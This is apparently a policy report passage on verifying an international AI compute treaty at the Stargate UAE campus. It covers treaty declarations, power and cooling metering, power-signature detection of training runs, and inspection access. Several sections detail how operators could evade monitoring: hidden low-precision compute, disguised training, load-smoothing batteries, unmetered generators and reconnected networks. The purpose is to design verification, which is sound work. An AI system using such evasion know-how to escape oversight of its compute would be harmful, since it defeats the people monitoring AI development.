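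Even a treaty that accommodated outsiders would have to settle whether Oracle could run chips at the campus. Scher and colleagues would let outsiders rent computing from monitored sites in member states, so OpenAI could remain a customer. But they would allow only members to own or operate potentially dangerous AI chips, and they don't explain whether a company from a non-member state may run chips in a member state.

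### If the treaty caps national capacity

So far neither government has had a reason to prefer a smaller number, but a cap on each country's total computing capacity would give them one. Scher and colleagues do not propose such a cap, though they would let the governing council limit how many AI chips the world makes each year. But arms treaties have often limited national totals. The START I treaty of 1991, for example, barred the United States and the Soviet Union from deploying more than 6,000 nuclear warheads each.

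In another hypothetical case, the treaty allows the United States 50,000 megawatts of AI capacity, and American companies already use 49,600 at home. It allows the UAE 500, and the campus is the only Emirati site.

- If the host declares everything, the UAE has 1,000 megawatts and is 500 over its limit. The United States has 400 to spare.
- If the home state declares, the United States has 50,400 megawatts and is 400 over. The UAE has 200 and could add another 300.

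Each government would argue for the rule that counts Oracle's halls toward the other's limit. Under the home-state rule, they could also bargain over individual halls. If Oracle handed three halls to Core42, the UAE would be at its limit of 500 megawatts. The United States would be over its limit by 100 megawatts, or one hall, because the site has 1,000 megawatts and the two countries together have room for only 900. Both governments would then be better off if one hall appeared on neither list, and matching their reports can't catch an omission that both want.

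Governments can also have a reason to declare too much capacity. If the governing council limited chip production and shared out replacement chips in proportion to declared capacity, both governments would want to claim halls 1 to 8, and counting those halls twice would make the world total too high.

A better arrangement would set two limits for each state, as the 1999 revision of the treaty on conventional forces in Europe would have done for tanks. One limit would cover everything on the state's territory, and the other everything its companies operate anywhere. The UAE would then have 1,000 megawatts counted toward its territorial limit whether Oracle or Core42 ran the halls, so it could not reduce that total by relabeling them. The United States could still lower its operator total by passing halls to Core42, but this would raise the UAE's operator total by the same amount, giving the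 UAE a reason to object. Negotiators would have to agree on two numbers for every country instead of one. They would also need to give the UAE a territorial limit large enough for the campus, which other small states might resent.

### A model clause

Matched reporting is the best option in this comparison if the host's list is used for the total. A clause like the following, which is an illustration and not taken from any existing draft, would put it into effect.

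> 1. Each Party shall declare every hall on its territory that contains a covered chip cluster, whoever owns or operates the hall.
> 2. Each Party shall also declare every such hall abroad if the operator's ultimate parent company has its headquarters in that Party's territory. The operator is the company that controls who may use the computers.
> 3. Both declarations shall give the hall number assigned by the Technical Body, the operator's name, and the number and type of AI chips present at noon Universal Time on the first day of each quarter. Each Party shall draw its figures from records it obtained or checked independently of the other.
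> 4. The Technical Body shall compare the two declarations and count each hall once in the world total. If they differ, both Parties shall explain the difference within ten days.
> 5. The host state answers for any hall missing from its declaration. The operator's home state answers for a false chip count in a hall that it must declare under paragraph 2. For all other halls, the host state answers for both missing halls and false chip counts.
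> 6. These duties apply to each Party even if the other state concerned is not a Party.
> 7. Any limit on territorial capacity shall apply to halls under paragraph 1. Any limit on operated capacity shall apply to halls that a Party's companies operate at home or abroad.

Paragraph 5 assigns responsibility according to what each state actually controls. The UAE can find out whether a building exists and contains computers, so it is responsible for any halls missing from the declaration. The United States can force Oracle to disclose its records, so it is responsible for the chip count. If Oracle lied to both governments and their reports matched, the United States would be responsible.

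The ten days in paragraph 4 are a compromise. Scher and colleagues would give a state five days to clarify a concern, but a physical recount of 50,000 chips could take longer. They note that the Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten.

The clause has no margin of error, because chips are countable. A tolerance of 1 percent would allow 500 unexplained chips in each hall and 4,000 across Oracle's eight halls. That is about 9,200 H100-equivalents, or 575 times the draft treaty's threshold for a cluster. Requiring exact counts would regularly cause false alarms, because engineers swap out failed machines and someone will record a batch on the wrong day. The Technical Body would need staff to sort these cases out, and it would have to avoid treating each one as a violation.

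The paperwork is manageable for one site. Ten Emirati entries and eight American ones each quarter come to 72 a year. The full 5 gigawatts would require 360 a year if the halls were the same size and had the same mix of operators. Hall numbers should not depend on the campus staying in one place, because later phases may be spread across the country, according to a report carried by The Straits Times. The burden would be heavier for states that host many foreign operators and have few officials who can tell one type of chip from another.

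Oracle would also lose some secrecy, since the UAE would learn the number and type of its chips in each hall. But Khazna already supplies the power and cooling, and anyone who knows that a hall draws 100 megawatts can estimate that it holds 50,000 chips. The clause doesn't cover customers, workloads or training code, which the company has much better reason to protect. A treaty that limits training would therefore still need another way to find out what the chips are doing.

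## Would shared power and cooling defeat separate declarations?

The invented ledger of ten halls works only if someone knows how much power each hall uses. When one landlord supplies every tenant, that depends on where the meters are. If Oracle's and Core42's halls share a substation and chillers, a meter at the fence measures only their combined use, so neither government can check its own list against it.

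Each chip sits in one rack in one hall, so inspectors inside the hall can count it wherever its power comes from. But shared utilities weaken the checks that people can make without entering a hall, and those checks may be the only way to learn of a hall that neither government declared.

### From the substation to the rack

The campus's electrical drawings are not public, but large data centers follow a fairly standard pattern. High-voltage lines end at a substation, where transformers lower the voltage. Switchgear (cabinets of circuit breakers) then divides the supply into feeders for the buildings, and more transformers lower the voltage to about 400 volts. The power then passes through an uninterruptible power supply, whose batteries carry the load until backup generators start. Distribution units deliver it to the racks.

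A meter can measure one operator's power use separately wherever everything downstream of it belongs to that operator. Racks usually have two independent feeds in case one fails, so an inspector who reads only one of the two meters sees about half the load. Some buildings also keep a reserve battery system that can take over for any hall. While Oracle's hall runs on the reserve, a meter on its usual supply reads too low. Meters on the distribution units still capture the hall's full load, provided that inspectors add up both feeds.

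Nearly all the electricity that enters a chip leaves it as heat. In racks like those planned for Stargate UAE, liquid flows through metal plates on the chips and carries most of the heat to a heat exchanger. The building's water loop then carries it to chillers or other coolers outside. A heat meter on one hall's pipes can measure that hall's heat, but once the warm water from Oracle's and Core42's halls has mixed in a common return pipe, no instrument at the chillers can measure how much heat came from each.

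| Point | What passes through it | Can a meter there separate Oracle from Core42? |
|---|---|---|
| Grid line and substation | Power for the whole site | No |
| Feeder to a building | Power for one building | Only if the building has one operator |
| Distribution units in a hall | Power for one operator's racks | Yes |
| Backup generators | Emergency power, often for several halls | Usually not |
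| Water pipes of one hall | Heat from one operator's racks | Yes, with a heat meter |
| Shared chillers | Heat from all the halls | No |

A formula can still divide the electricity used by the shared chillers. If Oracle's halls produce 80 percent of the heat, the formula assigns Oracle 80 percent of the chillers' power. This accounting convention is good enough for billing, but it would assign power to Oracle even if an undeclared hall were using part of the cooling.

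### What is public about Abu Dhabi

Official statements do not identify the lines or substations that will supply the campus. The nuclear part of its power must come over the public grid, since the UAE's only nuclear plant, Barakah, is more than 200 kilometers west of Abu Dhabi city.

The emirate is expanding its power supply partly for AI. MEED's *AI accelerates UAE power generation projects sector* (2025) describes a $9.8 billion program that includes 5.2 gigawatts of solar power with batteries, a 1-gigawatt gas plant in Al Dhafra and new grid links. Sustainability ME News' *TAQA, EWEC Reach Financial Close on 1 GW Al Dhafra Power Plant* reports that the gas plant has a 24-year contract to sell its output to EWEC, Abu Dhabi's state-owned power buyer. Neither report names the campus as a customer, and the contract with EWEC suggests that the plant's electricity goes into the grid.

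A less reliable account puts gas turbines on the site itself. AIgazine's *OpenAI building UAE AI site with 1GW power capacity* cites a report by the research firm SemiAnalysis of four 340-megawatt turbines, which would deliver about 1 gigawatt in the desert heat. The campus is reportedly near Al Dhafra Air Base, so both accounts could describe the same plant, but that is a guess.

Abu Dhabi allows companies to generate their own power on site under a "self-supply" license, according to Chambers' *Power Generation, Transmission and Distribution 2026* (2026). If Khazna or a partner did so, a treaty body that relied on the utility's grid meter could miss a gigawatt. The body would also need a meter on every generator.

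Less is public about cooling. Epoch AI lists the cooling type at Stargate UAE as "Unknown". Nobody has published whether the two finished buildings share chillers, how many feeders they have, or whether Khazna meters each hall. Khazna probably has some meters for its tenants, because such landlords normally charge for electricity, but no treaty body has tested or sealed them.

A declaration in megawatts has to specify where the power is measured. Khazna's announcement, as reported by Telecompaper, describes the first two buildings' 200 megawatts as "computing capacity", and Epoch AI treats the figure as power for the computing equipment alone, excluding cooling and electrical losses. Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes that a site's peak demand is 1.2 times its computing power if one of the largest cloud companies runs it, and 1.4 times otherwise. The two buildings might therefore draw 240 to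 280 megawatts at peak, measured at the site boundary. An inspector who read "200 megawatts" in a declaration and measured 280 might suspect that hidden machines were using the other 80, which is enough for 40,000 B200 chips at 2 kilowatts each, even if it all went to cooling and electrical losses.

### The residual

The residual is the power entering a shared site minus the power accounted for in all declarations and measured losses. The following invented example uses the ledger's ten halls but separates the racks' power from the cooling.

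| | Power |
|---|---|
| Entering the site | 1,000 MW |
| Racks in Oracle's eight halls | 640 MW |
| Racks in Core42's two halls | 160 MW |
| Shared cooling | 150 MW |
| Losses, lighting and offices | 40 MW |
| **Residual** | **10 MW** |

Ten megawatts is 1 percent of the supply and enough to run about 5,000 B200s at 2 kilowatts each, including cooling. If the shared chillers cool the hidden chips, the same ten megawatts could run about 6,250. At 40 percent of their top speed, 5,000 B200s perform about 4.5 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. In 62 hours they would pass 10²⁴ operations, the limit above which the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues bans training runs. A 1 percent error in the site's electricity accounts could therefore hide a prohibited training run every three days.

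A cluster at the draft's declaration threshold would draw far too little power for a site meter to detect. The threshold is sixteen H100-equivalents, which would draw about 14 kilowatts if the chips were B200s, or 0.0014 percent of a gigawatt.

Meter error alone could explain the entire 10-megawatt residual, even if nobody had hidden anything. Under international standards, a class 0.2 S meter, the kind that utilities use for very large customers, may be wrong by 0.2 percent under normal load, and a class 0.5 S meter by 0.5 percent. At high voltages, a meter works through current and voltage transformers, which each add an error of about 0.2 percent if the equipment is good. If all three errors at the substation make the reading too high, they add up to 6 megawatts. If the hall meters are class 0.5 S and all read low, they miss another 4 megawatts, which brings the total to 10.

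Measuring for longer does not help much, because a meter that reads 0.2 percent high will normally do so all year. A sudden change in power use is easier to detect than a steady hidden load. If a hidden hall started up one night, the site meter would show a jump of 10 megawatts despite its constant error. An inspector would still have to distinguish that jump from the effects of weather and ordinary swings in computing, and an operator could avoid a sudden jump by turning the machines on a few at a time.

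Heat meters are less accurate than electricity meters. They multiply the flow of water by the difference in temperature between the supply and return pipes, and both measurements introduce errors. Under the European standard, which has three classes based on the flow sensor, the permitted errors for a class 2 sensor and a difference of 10°C can add up to about 4 percent. For a hall with 80 megawatts of racks, that is about 3 megawatts, or 2,000 chips. The electricity meter on the same hall would be off by at most 0.4 megawatts, or 250 chips. But a heat meter can detect machines on a hidden power cable, which an electricity meter would miss, because they still warm the water.

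A small residual doesn't prove that a site has no hidden computing, either. Khazna could list the hidden hall's 10 megawatts as cooling, and the accounts would balance. It could also run the hall from an unmetered generator, so the power would never appear in the accounts. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest inspecting the site for hidden cables and unmetered generators, and comparing the power readings with the site's cooling equipment and heat.

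Separate declarations also leave open which state the 10 megawatts belong to. The US government can point out that Oracle's halls match its list, the UAE can do the same for Core42's, and both can be right. Unless the treaty makes one state responsible for the residual, no one has to explain it.

### Checking the total from space

Outsiders can estimate a site's total power without cooperation. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* points out that chillers are hard to hide. Epoch AI uses the type, number and size of cooling units in satellite images to estimate how much heat they can remove. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, it counted seven cooling towers with two large fans each and calculated a capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit document gave almost exactly the same capacity.

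Epoch AI's estimates were nearly perfect in the two cases where it could learn the true cooling capacity. In other cases, its estimates were 77 to 118 percent of reference values based on less direct evidence, such as the number of chips. These results somewhat overstate the model's accuracy, because Epoch AI had adjusted the model using the same reference data. More broadly, Epoch AI judges that its estimates of computing power fall within a factor of 1.4 of the truth 80 percent of the time. For a 1,000-megawatt site, that means an estimate of roughly 700 to 1,400 megawatts.

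Misidentifying equipment can cause much larger errors. Epoch AI first calculated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin, an impossible figure for a building of that size, because it mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious outdoor cooling equipment, so the method doesn't work on them.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends using satellite images alongside other verification methods, which seems right for Abu Dhabi. The images could reveal an undeclared 300-megawatt expansion, but not a 10-megawatt residual. For now, they couldn't reveal even the 300-megawatt expansion at Stargate UAE, because the only high-resolution image Epoch AI lists shows the buildings half finished.

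A better image would still show only the combined cooling capacity. Twenty chillers on a roof could serve Oracle's racks, Core42's or both. Epoch AI acknowledges that even after a perfect analysis of a data center, it sometimes doesn't know who uses the facility or what portion they use.

### Dividing the total between operators

None of the studies discussed here measured a real site with two operators. The case that a site's electricity use can be divided between two operators rests on electrical metering, which is mature technology, and on some design work by verification researchers.

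According to Baker and colleagues, a few standard electricity meters might cover a whole data center, while precise readings from individual chips could require redesigned servers with a measuring device beside each of thousands of chips. Finer measurement gives smaller errors because it leaves less power use by other equipment to subtract.

The ledger's 500,000 chips would fill nearly 7,000 racks, but a treaty body would need meters only at the boundary of each hall to separate Oracle from Core42. Installing them is cheap if the building already has a separate feeder for each hall. If one distribution unit serves both companies' racks, electricians would have to meter the individual circuits or rewire the room. Negotiators should therefore ask for Khazna's drawings before they write the rule. Most of the campus is not yet built, and for those buildings the treaty could require one operator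 per feeder.

### Telling training from other work

A meter on Oracle's hall measures how much energy Oracle used, which is a poor guide to how much computing it did. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) asked how much hidden work a perfect meter could miss. They ran their experiments on one Nvidia A100, an older chip than those planned for Abu Dhabi, and relied on its built-in energy counter.

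The energy needed for one 16-bit operation ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), mostly because some numbers take more energy to multiply than others. A verifier who can't see the numbers has to accept any total in that range. A cheating operator could do its declared work at the low end and spend the difference on hidden 8-bit operations, which cost as little as 0.51 picojoules each. The hidden work also has to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. If *h* is the share of the chip's capacity that the declared work needs, the upper limit on hidden work is the smaller of two quantities:

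> energy limit = *h* × (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51 + 0.26
>
> time limit = 2 × (1 − *h*)

The 0.26 comes from uncertainty about how much power the chip draws when idle. The 2 is there because the A100 can perform 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones. The two limits meet when *h* is 0.42, where both equal 1.16. So in the worst case, the meter can't rule out hidden work equal to 116 percent of what the chip could do running declared work nonstop.

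That is an upper bound and may not be achievable. Kimpson and colleagues constructed a schedule to match the expected energy, and it hid at least 41 percent. With extra restrictions, such as letting the verifier rerun the declared work under the same conditions, the upper bound fell to 5.9 percent. Power readings can therefore support a check on declared computing but can't replace it. Even a residual of zero would not show that the declared chips did only declared work.

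A verifier could also compare the hours that chips were active with the hours that the declared work should have taken. Suppose Oracle declares 10²³ operations on B200s, which would take about 31,000 chip-hours at 40 percent of top speed. If the meters show 40,000 active chip-hours, 9,000 are unexplained. But an honest operator whose software ran at 31 percent of top speed would also have used 40,000. Baker and colleagues propose that the verifier assume high efficiency and, if necessary, help the operator reach it.

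The pattern of power use over time is more informative than the total. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, put a probe on the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and took 10 million readings a second. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier separated training, inference (running a finished model) and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy on models left out of its training data. They also altered training programs in four ways to make them look like inference, and tested each disguise against a detector hardened against the other three. The detector caught at least 99 percent of the training in three of the four tests.

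A cheating operator might also mix training with inference. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses H200 recordings with short episodes of training hidden inside declared inference, which is closer to what inspectors would face.

These probes sit next to the chip, so using them would require access to every server. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) looked for a signal of training at the meter for a whole facility. In most large training runs, thousands of chips calculate and then exchange results in step, about once a second, and power rises and falls with each cycle. The frequency of the cycle drifts as hardware slows down or heats up, so the researchers used a method from sonar that tracks a tone as its frequency changes. It detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs, with a false alarm rate of 1 percent.

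The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. Billing meters commonly record one value every 15 or 30 minutes, which would erase the rhythm. Of eight ways to hide the training, only extreme variation in the amount of work per cycle defeated the detector, hiding training in up to 73 percent of five-minute observations. Over a full day, the detector still caught at least 87 percent of the runs. In small-scale tests, the disguise also required 93 to 267 percent more computing to get an equally good model.

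All the facility power data came from a simulation, in which the main job used 90 percent of the AI equipment's peak power. The methods for disguising training included lowering its share to as little as 20 percent. The 5,000 hidden chips in the earlier example would be about 1 percent of the site, well below that. Even a strong signal on a shared feed would show only that someone on the campus was training. Inspectors would need meters on individual halls to tell whether it was Oracle or Core42.

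A large enough battery between the chips and the meter could also flatten the load and remove the training signal, a case that Kimpson and colleagues did not model. Data center and grid operators already have an innocent reason to smooth the load, since rapid swings of hundreds of megawatts strain a power system. Khazna might install such batteries for all the campus's tenants at once, which could remove the training signal from Oracle's metered load even if Oracle had not asked for them. Meters on the tenants' side of the batteries would solve this.

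### How other rules treat shared utilities

The Chemical Weapons Convention defines a "plant site" as a local group of one or more plants "under one operational control", together with common infrastructure such as utilities, repair shops and warehouses. A boiler house that makes no chemicals is therefore part of the site. This works well for a complex that one company runs, but if Oracle and Core42 each control their own halls, those halls would form two plant sites, and the definition doesn't assign the shared chillers to either. If Khazna counts as having operational control, the whole campus is one plant site and includes the chillers.

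The Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives nuclear inspectors broader information and access than ordinary safeguards, avoids this problem by starting with an area of land. The state marks out a "site" around each nuclear facility, which also takes in nearby installations that provide or use "essential services", including certain waste treatment and storage buildings. The state must supply a map of the site and describe every building and its use. Under this model, the UAE would have to describe a cooling plant on the campus whether it served Oracle, Core42 or both. However, the state draws the boundary, and because published figures for the campus's area differ (26 and 19.2 square kilometers), a good deal of equipment could end up outside it.

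The European Union's 2024 reporting rules are the closest in subject. They require data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing power to report their total energy use and their computing equipment's energy use separately each year. The difference between the two figures is the energy that goes to cooling and losses. In a colocation data center, where customers install their own machines in a building someone else runs, the building's operator reports for the site. In Abu Dhabi, that operator would be Khazna.

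The EU collects these reports to improve energy efficiency, and it publishes only aggregated figures. The reports would establish a site's total consumption but not each customer's share. A treaty could take its boundary from the Additional Protocol and use the EU's separation of computing from cooling, but it would have to add its own way to divide consumption among customers.

### A shared network

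Two halls can form a single computer if they share a fast network, but not merely because they share a transformer. In the invented building described earlier, Oracle ran 40,000 chips and Core42 ran 5,000, with no cable between the two halls. Technicians could join the halls with a bundle of optical fibers without changing either chip count or moving any equipment. Both declarations would still be accurate, but neither would show that the halls now formed a 45,000-chip computer.

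The American company Cisco supplies Stargate UAE's network equipment, according to Converge Digest's *Stargate UAE G42 and OpenAI plan 1 GW cluster in Abu Dhabi*. No public document shows whether other tenants will connect to the same network. Some sharing is likely, since tenants of large data centers commonly use the landlord's cable routes and the rooms where outside telephone and internet lines enter.

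An inspector can't treat every link between halls as suspicious, but can learn a lot from a link's capacity. Suppose the companies train one model with a trillion parameters (its adjustable numbers) across the halls. Each time the halls combine their results, they may need to send about 2 terabytes in each direction. That takes almost 11 minutes over a link of 25 gigabits per second, the draft treaty's threshold for a networked cluster, but ordinary training would need an exchange every few seconds. A text service, by contrast, needs only a few megabits per second to send 100,000 words a second.

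Scher and Thiergart consider network limits based on this difference one of the more promising ways to prevent large training runs. They describe groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside, which are fast enough for text but too slow for training. Inspectors would need physical access, but not the operator's code. These limits would also restrict each operator within its own halls, which is much more than is needed to keep Oracle's and Core42's computing separate. A milder version would limit only the speed of links between operators.

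Neither version is foolproof, because some newer training methods exchange results once every few hundred steps instead of at every step and could work with an 11-minute transfer. Scher and Thiergart expect such advances to let many data centers act as one.

Whether the network is a greater problem than shared power depends on what the treaty limits. If it only requires states to declare chips, a cable between two declared halls changes nothing, and the residual is the bigger worry because it might conceal undeclared chips. If it limits training, as the draft by Scher and colleagues does, the network is the bigger worry. Good meters can separate two operators' power permanently, but operators can join networks that were separate during an inspection by changing settings the next day. Putting each operator on its own campus would not remove this problem, because fibers can also connect Oracle's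 halls in Abu Dhabi to a data center in Dubai or Texas.

### Meters, declarations and counts

The obvious first step is to sub-meter every hall. This replaces the single campus figure with one for each hall, and class 0.5 S meters reduce the uncertainty for each hall to a few hundred chips. The meters can't detect equipment on a circuit that bypasses them, and if Khazna owns and reads them, the treaty body is relying on a company with close ties to the host state.

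Sealed meters reduce that dependence. The treaty body would choose the meters, put them in casings that show tampering, and point cameras at them. Baker and colleagues suggest following the practice of nuclear inspectors, who read their instruments on site under the owner's supervision. The owner could also open a random sample of the devices to check that they recorded nothing they shouldn't. This would matter to Oracle, because a meter fast enough to detect training might reveal commercially useful details about its work. Negotiators could agree on a billing-speed meter to measure the division of power without agreeing on a faster one to detect training, since the two would raise different objections. Sealed meters won't reveal a generator that has no meter, so someone still has to look for those in the plant rooms.

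A separate declaration for common infrastructure would deal with the residual. The host state is the natural choice to file it, because only Khazna handles all of the site's power and cooling. Two more paragraphs, again purely illustrative, could follow the model clause on halls:

> 8. The host state shall declare all equipment that serves the halls of more than one operator, including substations, generators, batteries, chillers and network links. Each quarter it shall report the power that entered or was generated at the site, the power delivered to each hall, and the power used for cooling.
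> 9. The host state shall explain any difference between the first of these figures and the sum of the others that is larger than the combined error of the meters. It may require operators to admit its officials to their halls for this purpose.

The UAE might object that it would have to answer for 10 megawatts that were really Oracle's. Paragraph 9 gives it a way to find out, though Oracle and the US government would want limits on what officials could see. The gap is larger if the host is the one hiding the hall, because it would then be explaining its own violation. The treaty body would have to depend on sealed meters, satellite images and the home state's report.

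Counting chips avoids most of these difficulties. A count doesn't depend on the weather, the efficiency of the chillers or how much energy a chip uses to multiply by zero, and it can work at the scale of the draft's 16 H100-equivalents, where power readings are useless. But it doesn't show what the chips are doing or whether a cable joins them to the hall next door, and it covers only the rooms that inspectors enter. The 5,000 chips in the residual would fill about 70 racks, which fit in one large room. On a campus of 26 square kilometers, the power lines and water pipes are probably the best guide to where that room is.

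## Who would let inspectors in, and what could they see?

Inspectors can count chips only if they can reach the room that holds them. In Abu Dhabi they would need Emirati visas, then access through a gate and plant rooms that Khazna presumably controls, and finally through a hall door that Oracle controls. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight treaty proposals. Seven include on-site inspectors, and six include challenge inspections, which are short-notice searches of a place where someone suspects a violation. But Koopmanschap and Barten assessed only technical feasibility, not the legal, commercial and sovereignty problems that make inspection hard at this site. Inspection is fairly easy technically. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates physical inspection as deployable now, although it takes a lot of labor and can't monitor a site continuously.

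### A visit to Oracle's hall 5

The following inspection is an invented example set in hall 5 from the earlier ledger, where Oracle runs 50,000 of its own chips in a Khazna building. It assumes that both the United States and the UAE have joined the treaty. Scher and colleagues leave most inspection procedures to later annexes, so the procedures here come from the Chemical Weapons Convention's Verification Annex, as published on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site.

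Governments can first refuse inspectors long before a visit. The treaty body sends out its list of inspectors, and each government has 30 days to reject names and to issue visas valid for at least two years. The UAE can reject inspectors at this stage, but the United States can do so only if the treaty treats Oracle's hall as an American facility in a host country. Khazna and Oracle can only lobby their governments. When the team lands, Emirati officials may check its equipment and keep out anything that isn't on the approved list.

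The inspection team needs Khazna's guards to let it through the gate. A treaty binds states, not companies, so the UAE would need a law or a license condition that requires Khazna to admit inspectors. Emirati officials could also close the road, for example during a missile alert. Once inside, the team gets a briefing of up to three hours on layout and safety.

Khazna also owns the plant rooms. Oracle has fewer secrets to protect there, though the meters would show how hard its machines are working. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention may not operate any equipment and have to ask the site's staff to do it. Under the same rule, a team that wanted to switch off one power feed to see which hall it supplied would have to ask a Khazna engineer, who would probably refuse because paying customers depend on that feed.

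The UAE could order Oracle's local subsidiary to let inspectors into the data hall, while the United States could order the parent company to keep them out. Oracle's lease isn't public. Such leases commonly let the landlord in for repairs and emergencies, but that would hardly cover a team of foreign inspectors.

Inspectors can count the hall's roughly 695 racks from the aisle. To confirm that each rack holds 72 chips, someone has to pull out trays and read serial numbers, and Oracle will want to limit how often that happens. In halls 7 and 8, G42 could object too, because the ledger lists it as the owner of the chips. Inspectors can open fewer racks by sampling at random. If 35 racks (5 percent) don't match the declaration, a sample of 56 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. If only one rack is wrong, the chance is 8 percent, and even one rack is far above the draft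 treaty's threshold.

The last category is records, such as the inventory, the maintenance log and the customer list. Chemical weapons inspectors may examine the records they consider relevant and interview staff, but representatives of the inspected state sit in on the interviews. If that state is the UAE, Emirati officials would listen while an Oracle engineer described Oracle's systems. An American official should therefore be in the room too, much as both governments sharing a base in Europe escorted inspectors there. OpenAI, as the user, does not control access to any part of the site. But it may be the only company that can explain its workloads, so it could refuse to tell inspectors what the chips are doing and leave them with no one else to ask.

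### The same visit to Core42's hall 9

Hall 9 also holds 50,000 chips, but Core42 operates it and G42 owns the chips. Khazna and Core42 both belong to G42, so one corporate group with close ties to the Emirati government controls access to everything from the gate to the customer records.

| Step | Who could refuse at Oracle's hall 5 | Who could refuse at Core42's hall 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Names and visas | UAE; US if the treaty gives it a say | UAE |
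| Gate | UAE, Khazna | UAE, Khazna |
| Plant room | UAE, Khazna | UAE, Khazna |
| Hall | Oracle, alone or on US orders | Core42, alone or on UAE orders |
| Rack | Oracle; US through export law | Core42; US through export law |
| Records | Oracle, OpenAI and other users | Core42 and its users, perhaps an Emirati ministry |

Hall 9 could be quicker to inspect because one Emirati order would open all of it, but concealment there would be less likely to be reported. If Khazna hid a power cable near hall 5, an Oracle engineer might notice and tell Washington, whereas the staff around hall 9 all work for the same Emirati group. If hall 9's main user were the Emirati armed forces, the UAE could also cite national security to keep inspectors out, an argument it could hardly make about Oracle's ordinary commercial customers.

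### What the draft treaty would require

The draft by Scher and colleagues is stricter than the chemical rules in most respects. Declared facilities must be open to physical inspection, and states must accept continuous on-site checks of how the chips are used. The Technical Body chooses the methods, which may include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power and network traffic. If it can't be sure enough that the chips are not doing prohibited work, they must be switched off. Oracle could therefore lose the use of the whole hall if it refused to let inspectors in, which is a better incentive than a fine.

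Under the draft treaty, any member may request a challenge inspection given credible information about dangerous AI activities. The Executive Council, initially the United States and China, must approve the request by consensus. The host then has 24 hours to grant access. A state can face at most 20 such inspections a year on its territory. While the team waits, officials from a member state may search people and vehicles leaving the site. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives the host up to 108 hours after the team arrives in the country to grant access, and it exempts private cars leaving the site from search. That exemption would be a mistake for AI, because seven GB300 chips exceed the draft's threshold and would fit in a car.

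The consensus rule gives the United States a veto over any search of hall 5. If China suspected that Oracle was hiding a training run in Abu Dhabi, the United States could vote no, and it could protect Core42 the same way. The UAE has no vote. The inspected state has to approve the inspection team, so the UAE might delay a search by objecting to inspectors, but the draft leaves open whether the UAE or the United States is the inspected state for hall 5. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the members of a much larger council vote to stop it. That default would suit this campus better because the two governments most involved in it are partners.

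The rules on training are more intrusive. An American and a Chinese inspector must both approve any run above 10²² operations, and either can refuse or demand changes. There is no Emirati inspector, even if the model belongs to an Emirati ministry.

The inspectors may not take data or storage devices. But the state must give the Technical Body copies of the model on request, including the finished version, and the Technical Body must pass everything it receives to the United States and China, so on a plain reading China could get the model. That might be tolerable for a new model, which could be trained with no more than 10²⁴ operations. But the draft also permits further training of existing models, up to 10²³ operations. If OpenAI spent 5 × 10²² operations adapting its best existing model for Emirati courts, the copy it handed over would contain nearly everything in the original. Scher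 and colleagues probably didn't intend this, since they also want verification to reveal no more than necessary.

### Chinese inspectors in an American hall

The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China in return for Nvidia chips and other American technology, according to the Reuters report in The Straits Times. Letting a Chinese official read OpenAI's training code in Abu Dhabi would come close to what Washington wanted that deal to prevent.

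The contradiction is smaller than it looks, at least for the United States. As a founding member of the treaty, it would already have accepted Chinese inspectors in its own data centers and gained the right to send Americans into China's. The UAE would get much less in return, because the draft reserves these approvals for American and Chinese inspectors. It would also need a written release from its promises to Washington, since complying with one American agreement could otherwise break another.

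Inspectors from third states would solve most of the problem for chip counts. The Chemical Weapons Convention bars nationals of the requesting and inspected states from challenge inspection teams. If China asked for a search of hall 5, and the treaty treated both the United States and the UAE as inspected states, the team might come from Japan, Brazil and Kenya. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China to insist on doing their own verification. That is a strong argument against relying on third states to judge whether training code is dangerous, but a much weaker one for counting racks, because a second team can repeat the count.

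A neutral body with permanent staff would help only if it could keep secrets from its most powerful members, which the draft's Technical Body can't do. Negotiators would have to let it tell China that it found the declared 50,000 chips without sharing its photographs.

Remote instruments could let foreign inspectors stay out of the data hall on most days. Baker and colleagues describe taps that record the data passing between chips, sensors that measure power, and security features built into the chips, with confidential analysis of the results. But they expect cheaters to be able to get around these devices until research makes substantial progress. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) explores how to monitor the link between a data center's clusters and the outside world without a processor that both sides have to trust. On this campus, each operator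 would need its own outside link, or the monitor would mix Oracle's traffic with Core42's. Some visits would still be needed to install the instruments and check their seals.

Alternatively, American and Emirati staff could do the work while inspectors watch. An inspector would draw rack numbers at random, an Oracle technician would pull out a tray from each rack, and the inspector would read the serial number. Watching by video would be less reliable, because the staff would control the camera and could show the same rack twice under different numbers.

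Counts would probably work best with inspectors from third states in the aisle, the operator's technicians at the racks, and one Emirati and one American escort. Training approvals have no comparable solution, because someone China trusts would have to read the code.

### Covering the secrets

Under managed access, the inspected state may cover or limit what inspectors see, but it must try to answer their question in some other way. The chemical rules let a state remove papers, shroud equipment, log off computers and admit only individual inspectors to certain areas. It must then make "every reasonable effort" to show that what it covered is unrelated to the suspected violation, for instance by lifting part of the shroud. A state may limit access to protect national security, but not to conceal a violation.

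These rules need rewriting for a data center because inspectors would come to hall 5 to examine the computers, which are usually irrelevant to an inspection of a chemical plant. If Oracle shrouded every rack, the inspectors would learn little more than they could from the power meters.

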